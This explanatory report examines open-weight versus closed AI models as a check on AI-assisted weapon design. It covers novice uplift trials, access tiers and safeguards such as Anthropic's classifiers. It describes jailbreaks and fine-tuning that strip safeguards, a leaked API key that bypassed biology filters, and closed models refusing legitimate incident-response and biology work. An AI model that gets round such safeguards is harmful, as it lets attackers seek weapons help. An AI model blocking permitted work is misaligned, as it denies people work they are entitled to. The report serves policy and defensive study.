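# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models as a Control Point Against AI-Enabled Weapon Design

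## What is the difference between open-weight and closed models, and why might it matter for weapons?

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, meaning that they hold the weights on servers they control and sell access through a website or an app. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released theirs as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet, run and modify.

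Whether a model is open-weight or closed matters for weapons because the same model can help a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a biological weapon, a pathogen or toxin released on purpose to cause disease or death. Chemical and conventional weapons raise similar worries. For conventional weapons, the help might concern explosives or guidance software, which locates and steers a vehicle or munition. A company that runs its own model can refuse this help and notice who keeps asking for it, but it mostly loses both abilities once it publishes the weights. Governments and AI companies disagree about how much the refusals of closed models achieve while other capable models are free to download.

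### How a request travels

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a computer program adjusts a little at a time during training, until the model predicts its training data well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs very little. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's largest model, has 2.8 trillion weights. The file takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, so it can fit on an external hard drive from an electronics shop.

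A person using a closed model sends each request to a data centre and never handles the file of weights. The request carries something that identifies the user's account. At the data centre, a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers, may block the request as dangerous. If the request passes, the service converts the text into numbers and runs them through the weights to get a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. The service picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A classifier may then check the answer before the user sees it, and the company can keep a record of the exchange.

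An open-weight model running on the user's own machine does the same kind of calculation as a closed model, but there is no account, no classifier unless the user installs one, and no record that anybody else can read. The machine does not need an internet connection.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

Hosting a model brings four powers: to screen requests, to see patterns of use, to ban users, and to withdraw or repair the model.

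Publishing a model's weights removes most of the screening. A developer can release filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Other safeguards are contained in the weights themselves. These include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and the effects of pretraining data filtering, where the developer removes dangerous material from the data before first training the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*), which is right about the filters but too sweeping about the safeguards in the weights. Anyone who downloads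 the weights can attack the safeguards inside them by fine-tuning, i.e. by training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Safeguards differ in their tamper resistance, the amount of such modification they withstand before they fail.

A single question about a virus rarely shows why someone is asking. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A company that hosts a model can review everything an account has asked over several weeks. CBS News partly credits the closed system for the discovery that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from the comparison, but open-weight developers also acknowledge the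 difference. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that developers who have released weights can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, publishes open-weight models and has no commercial reason to exaggerate this loss.

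A developer can ban users by closing their accounts, but people who run a downloaded model don't need an account. The developer can attach a licence instead. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and its only condition on misuse is that users comply with applicable law. Its commercial conditions are more detailed. A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Some licences are stricter, but developers struggle to enforce them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

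When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the power to withdraw the model more completely than any other control. Once the file is on thousands of private machines, even a government directive can't take it offline. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, which the company had no way of taking back. In a more drastic withdrawal in June 2026, Anthropic took its new closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive. Two weeks later it won permission to reopen Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to O'Brien's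 (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

Some remedies remain after a developer publishes a model's weights. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, can delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, though nobody has to install it.

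Closed models allow only partial control over misuse, though open-weight models allow very little. Attackers still get past closed models' safeguards at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a host sees what people type but little of what they do with the answers. Thieves could also steal the weights, although there was no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

### The range between closed and open

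Between a model that never leaves the laboratory and a file on a stranger's computer there are several intermediate arrangements.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Who can screen, watch, ban and withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | The developer |
| Trusted access | Use abilities withheld from the public, after vetting | The developer, which also knows who the user is |
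| Public service | Send requests through an app or a program | The developer |
| Paid fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Retrain a copy without ever holding the weights | The developer, though retraining can weaken refusals |
| Open weights on a third party's servers | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune | The third party, on its own service only |
| Open weights run privately | Run, alter, copy and pass on the model | Nobody but the user |

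OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted access programmes. For instance, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to the model GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and public health. The company checks people before they use the model, rather than banning its use outright.

A closed model is most like an open one when its developer sells fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used the developer's fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's protections, and adds that the same attack is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The closed model's developer can still inspect the training data customers submit, or shut down the service.

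A third party that hosts an open-weight model can run classifiers and close accounts, which restores some control over how the model is used. Kimi K3 needs a server with several specialised processors, so Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another, or rent the hardware and run the model alone. The technical difficulty of removing safeguards also protects less than one might expect. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can remove them once and release the altered model, which people with few resources can then download.

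Press reports often call open-weight models open-source, which is usually inaccurate. An open-source model comes with its training code, data and documentation as well as its weights, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. Moonshot AI, for example, has not released all of K3's training data. The distinction matters a good deal to scientists trying to reproduce a model but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change its behaviour.

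Developers have moved back and forth along this range since 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and released progressively larger versions until November. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody leaked the weights onto a file-sharing network. That July, Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2. In 2024 a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed free copying and broad reuse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places both R1 and Kimi K3 close to the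 leading models of their day on popular benchmarks. Moonshot AI first offered K3 through its own service and published the weights on 27 July 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The following month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The weights appeared two weeks later, on 28 August, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. By then US policymakers were arguing over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

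### Access as a control point

A control point is a stage that a would-be weapon maker must pass through and where someone else can refuse, watch or delay them. Pharmacies serve this role for illegal methamphetamine, which can be made from pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines. American pharmacies keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, ask for identification, record the sale and limit how much one person can buy. This delays someone with a cold by a few minutes, but someone who supplies a drug laboratory has to make many purchases and leave a name at each. The system works only if every pharmacy follows the rule. If one shop in town sold the tablets from an open shelf, careful suppliers would buy there and stay out of the other shops' records.

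Restricting access to a closed model has the same weakness, because it protects only if no equally useful model is freely available. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the means they already had. A restriction can prevent, at most, the difference between what someone could do with the restricted model and what they could do with the best substitute, which might be an open-weight model or a textbook. Better classifiers on the closed model cannot increase that difference.

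The difference also shrinks with time. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, at less than a year on prominent general benchmarks. Those benchmarks cannot establish whether weapons-related abilities follow the same course, but if they do, a new closed model's refusals to give dangerous help would provide months of protection. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, might shorten that period. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), US officials have accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models, which the company denied.

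A closed company can argue that strict refusals are pointless because open models exist, and an open-weight developer can argue for the same reason that one more release changes little. Open-weight developers describe this in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by other available models and sources. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal where a model merely replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Either developer may be right about its own decision, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall.

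Controls on closed models can still catch people even if open-weight models offer a way around them, since not everyone who means harm looks for a model without controls. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research from July 2026 which found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as DeepSeek, including for work on explosive devices. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed services, so their operators could in principle have seen what the militants asked.

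## How much can AI help someone design a weapon?

AI models can do much of the reading, planning and programming that goes into a weapon, but very little of the physical work, so how much they help depends on the weapon. They help more with making a drone steer itself, since much of that work can be done at a desk, than with releasing a pathogen, which someone has to keep alive in a laboratory for weeks.

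### The stages of a weapons effort

Weapon makers need to know what to build, and they need skilled designers to turn that knowledge into a workable plan. They also need materials, people to build the weapon, and tests to show whether it works.

| Stage | Biological agent | Guidance software | What a model can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Published research covers most techniques | Textbooks and free autopilot code cover the basics | Finds and explains sources |
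| Skilled design | Planning experiments, running specialised biological software | Adapting code to a particular vehicle | Does part of a specialist's work |
| Materials | Organisms or DNA, supplies, an equipped laboratory | A computer, sensors, a vehicle | Advice only |
| Building | Weeks of delicate work with living material | Mostly code, plus some assembly | Writes the code, but can only coach someone at a bench |
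| Testing | Slow, dangerous and hard to hide | Largely in simulation, then in the field | Runs simulations, but cannot replace physical trials |

For biological weapons, knowledge was rarely the main obstacle even before chatbots existed. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that published protocols have described most of the relevant techniques for decades. The difficulties begin with laboratory work and continue after someone has a pathogen. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing and dissemination as stages that each require different skills.

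Language models are much better suited to guidance software than to biology, mainly because code gives quick feedback. When a program fails, the computer often reports an error within seconds, which the model can read before trying again. A cell culture can take days to fail, and a beginner may never learn why. A model can therefore come closer to replacing a scarce programmer than a scarce virologist. An evaluator can have a model write flight code and test it on a simulated drone. A weapon maker still needs a vehicle, sensors and a payload, and code that works in simulation can fail in real weather. Chemical weapons and explosives are closer to biology, since their makers need particular ingredients and can die handling them.

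### Defining uplift and marginal risk

For a given person and task, uplift is the difference between two chances:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best existing alternative.

Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to harm, and covers everyone who might try:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with the best existing alternative.

Risk here means expected harm. For each kind of attacker, this is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm a success would cause, and the total risk is the sum across all kinds of attacker. A model can therefore raise the risk by encouraging more people to try, even if it doesn't make anyone more capable.

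Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to weapons. In an invented example, a trained scientist with a laboratory has a 50% chance at each of the five stages, and the stages are independent, so the whole effort succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises the chances for knowledge and design to 90% brings the total to about 10%. A novice has the same 50% chances at knowledge and design, but only 5% at each of the other three stages. The model multiplies both people's overall chances by about 3.2, but it adds about 7 in 100 for the scientist and only 7 in 100,000 for the novice.

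People also disagree about which baseline to use when measuring how much risk a model adds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some organisations compare a new model with earlier states of the world, while others compare it with the company's own previous model or with competitors' models. The last two comparisons let risk build up over successive releases. If each release adds one percentage point to an attacker's chances and the rule allows two per release, ten releases can add ten points without breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore says that comparing a new open-weight model with earlier ones is not a sufficient test, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models.

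The best open-weight model is the right baseline for judging a restriction on a closed model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) adds that anyone comparing open with closed release should check how well the closed model's safeguards work rather than assume they do. Tse and colleagues found that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models.

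### What trials with novices found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of uplift in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose a virus that does not cause disease and that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

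The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks,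 Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access may also have moderately reduced success.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the main measure. Its designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have a nearly two-in-three chance of missing an effect that doubled the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the trial's advisory board. A finding of little uplift suits those companies, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design.

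The models tested are also old. The AI group began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and received GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. One of the trial's organisers, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), counted four launches of leading models during the trial. The organiser said it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so trials like this will probably keep lagging behind the latest models.

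Computer-based tests found much larger effects with models of about the same age. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers, and SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests.

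The novices didn't use much of the models' ability. On a test of practical virology problems, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI models averaged 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. A person who doesn't know the subject may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. In the laboratory trial, participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

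A newer analysis of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the models themselves caused many of the laboratory failures. It re-examined the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a computing problem that requires no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56), though some of those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make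 several of the earlier models' mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

All of these trials compared AI with the ordinary internet, so none of them measures what a closed model adds for someone who already has an open-weight model. Their results also don't carry over to guidance software, which depends far less on lab work.

### Can a model teach laboratory skill?

Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. If making a pathogen depends on such knowledge, a model that produces only text can't give a novice the skills they lack.

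Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research institute RAND, argue that safety assessments put too much trust in this barrier. They break technical work into elements that a model can describe in words, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011 without formal scientific training. He learned from online sources and repeatedly solved unexpected problems (*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, 2026). Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. One of the three, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight.

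Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues more fully against Brent and McKelvey's view. She says that people without basic training can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and supplies. Some know-how also belongs to a team rather than to any of its members, and is lost when the team breaks up. Her best evidence is the Soviet programme's transfer of anthrax weapon production to a plant in Kazakhstan. The staff there received detailed protocols and samples, but could not make the weapon until scientists from the original institute came to work beside them. The process took five years, including three spent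 adapting the method to the new site.

Olvera cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult sprayed what its members believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop but harmed nobody, because it had started with a harmless strain and then made further mistakes. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on Olvera's essay that the cult was unusually incompetent and that most of the lab work needs only basic training.

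Breivik's bomb shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work from text, but he used no AI model, so the case gives no evidence of uplift, and his materials were not alive. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, which doesn't establish that a novice could carry it out. The laboratory trial supports their view better. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because beginners traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Brent and McKelvey are probably right that many individual techniques are easier to learn than experts assume. But the Soviet case is about combining many techniques into a programme that produces a working weapon, which no trial with novices has tested.

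Automation could also weaken the barrier by doing the laboratory work in the novice's place. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where the model designed more than 36,000 experiments on producing a protein and the robots ran them. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the cost fell to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698. Both companies sell the technology they demonstrated. People also chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients along the way. For now, an attacker would need to own such a laboratory or get past the staff of one.

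### Can AI agents operate biological design tools?

Biologists use specialised software to predict how a mutation will change a virus or to design new proteins. These tools can help people develop vaccines or weapons, but most are hard for outsiders to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, could choose the right tool, run it and explain the results to someone untrained.

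RAND has tested the early steps of AI-assisted weapon design. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland et al., 2026) gave the same tasks to four closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Six of the seven scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about which tool performs a given function. On questions that described a biological design goal, many scores fell to between about 30% and 70%, partly because the closed models often refused.

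The agents also had to operate two tools, one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Many succeeded, but not reliably. When they failed, they had generally understood the software and chosen a sensible approach but made a single mistake, often in handling data. More biological detail in the instructions didn't consistently improve the results. Lee and colleagues suspect that a person supervising the agent could correct many of these mistakes, in which case their fully automated test understates the danger.

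RAND's study is unusual in comparing open-weight and closed models. The two kinds did about equally well on plain questions about tools, and the clearest difference was that the closed models refused far more often when a task looked risky. A user whose request a closed model refuses might therefore get help of similar quality from an open-weight one. But Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they did not measure uplift. They also made no proteins in a laboratory, and a design that looks plausible may not work.

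### Who gains, and what nobody has measured

Novices can learn the most from a model, but they are also the least able to notice its errors. Joe Torres, a co-author of the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices also lack a laboratory, which a model cannot provide.

Trained scientists can catch such errors, and many already have equipment and laboratory skills. A model that fills a gap in a neighbouring specialty could matter more to them than to a novice, as in the invented example above. But even trained scientists seem to get less help with laboratory work than with other tasks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but benefit less from it in laboratory work. Trials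 with experts are also harder to run. The organiser who wrote for METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the research is new, and that dangerous research needs closer oversight.

States can hire the specialists and buy the equipment, so a model would mostly save them time. The Soviet delays in Kazakhstan suggest that there is time to save, though a visit from experienced colleagues ended those delays. States can also run open-weight models on their own computers, so restrictions on closed models affect them less than any other attacker.

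No published study follows any of these groups along the whole path to an attack. A complete test would mean making and releasing a weapon, which is illegal and unethical, so researchers test harmless substitutes for single stages. Hong and colleagues, for example, supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Governments may know more about real attackers, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about attackers' technical difficulties remains confidential. Real cases of misuse provide only a little evidence, since companies that host models seldom learn what users go on to build.

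Researchers rely on estimates for the remaining stages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk without AI models, then estimates how much the models add. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied success by five.

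## What can a company do to keep its closed model from helping with weapons?

A company that hosts its own model can act against dangerous use at several points, from when someone opens an account until weeks after the model has answered. The best-tested safeguard is the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers made it slow and difficult for outsiders to get sustained help with biological weapons. They do little to stop people the company has already approved, and they are hard to extend from known pathogens to weapons engineering.

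### From the account to the refusal

A novice who wants a closed model's help with producing a dangerous virus first needs an account. A company can refuse to serve some countries, and can ask for a payment card or an identity document, which deters people who don't want to give their name. These checks miss anyone who disguises their location, borrows an account, or gets hold of an API key, the code that lets a program use the model in a customer's name. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained such a key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about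 it.

Once the novice has an account, the model will usually refuse a plainly worded request because it has been trained to. This training fails more often against a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that widely known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models unless classifiers also protect them. Refusals are improving, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests covered cyberattacks, not biology, and an attacker who fails can reword the request and try again.

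### How classifiers work, and how often they fail

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks. The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, generated training examples from them, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. This version needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Neither classifier processed the whole exchange, which was a weakness in the design because a disguised answer can look harmless without the question.

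Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's replacement, which reads each answer together with its question. It begins with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal calculations while it writes. The model has to do those calculations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate small language model reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

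final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the result is too high, the service blocks the answer, even partway through. Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack four versions of the system. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole field, and tested their attempts on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

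| Version | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last version. Their one serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and no method got the model to answer all eight questions. The drop in cost is clearer than the gain in security. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck.

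Bypassing a model's safeguards can also make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two methods of disguising requests on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. The added errors would matter most to novices, who struggle to spot them.

Skilled attackers do better than the bounty results suggest. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels.

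A host can repair its classifiers after a failure. To find weaknesses, Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month take part. It also hires firms to search criminal marketplaces for jailbreaks on sale. As of February 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak made public for its strongest biology safeguards since their launch in May 2025. It admitted that fixing the ones reported privately had taken longer than it hoped. A repair doesn't always hinder an attacker much, because other models may give the same help. After someone reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a better classifier to block it. But every other model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the open-weight developer Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of an attack on a software flaw as Fable 5.

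Classifiers also can't protect a model when they are switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there, The Next Web reports, and the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the record of flagged exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and employees who read the most worrying ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it is more likely to have similar gaps that it doesn't know about.

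### Reviewing an account over weeks

Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If so, there would be time to expose the project by reviewing the account's history. A review could also catch someone who asks only innocent-looking questions, a tactic that classifiers are meant to limit but can't rule out. People can defeat the review by spreading their questions across several accounts or companies. The review may also come too late if one long session gives them a plan they can follow alone. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether that is possible.

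Companies have put less work into this layer than the argument would lead one to expect. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic has since launched both models with a requirement to store all traffic for 30 days, which makes more review possible. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to respond differently to users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and says its safeguards now take better account of earlier conversations. Companies have no way of counting the suspicious accounts they miss.

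When a review finds misuse, the company can close the account and tell the authorities. CBS News reported that Anthropic did both with users whose requests could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers cases from the preceding nine months. A banned user can open another account under a different name or go to a competitor, but developers can make that harder by warning one another.

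### What refusals cost legitimate users

Claude refused 0.05% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' test, or one in 2,000. The rate is low partly because it averages over everyone who uses Claude, most of whom never ask about viruses. The refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles weapons work. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

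Anthropic accepted a much greater loss of legitimate use when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests indicated that the model could significantly help a malicious user in biology, so it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic gives examples of legitimate work that looks dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The classifier therefore also blocks requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. In August Anthropic narrowed this margin and reported about 85% fewer blocked biology requests. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret their laboratory results, but it still doesn't answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

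Hugging Face ran into the same problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into its systems during a cybersecurity test. Its security team first asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack. These models, which the team later named as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The company complained that safeguards on such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM 5.2 and ran it on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries (The Stack).

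Hugging Face's business is distributing open-weight models, so it benefits from this account. Still, the refusals delayed the defenders during a real attack, and an open-weight model was good enough to replace the closed ones. An attacker whom Claude refused could have made the same switch. However, the case concerns cybersecurity and doesn't show that open-weight models can replace closed ones in biology.

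### Trusted access for biologists

Companies try to reduce these drawbacks by relaxing safeguards for users they have vetted. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out OpenAI's conditions for its general models. An organisation must prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. It must also guard against misuse by its staff, name a person responsible for monitoring this, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion.

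OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for a separate programme. The model helps with tasks such as analysing proteins, planning experiments and troubleshooting laboratory work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the company first offered it to selected business customers with legitimate research and strong security.

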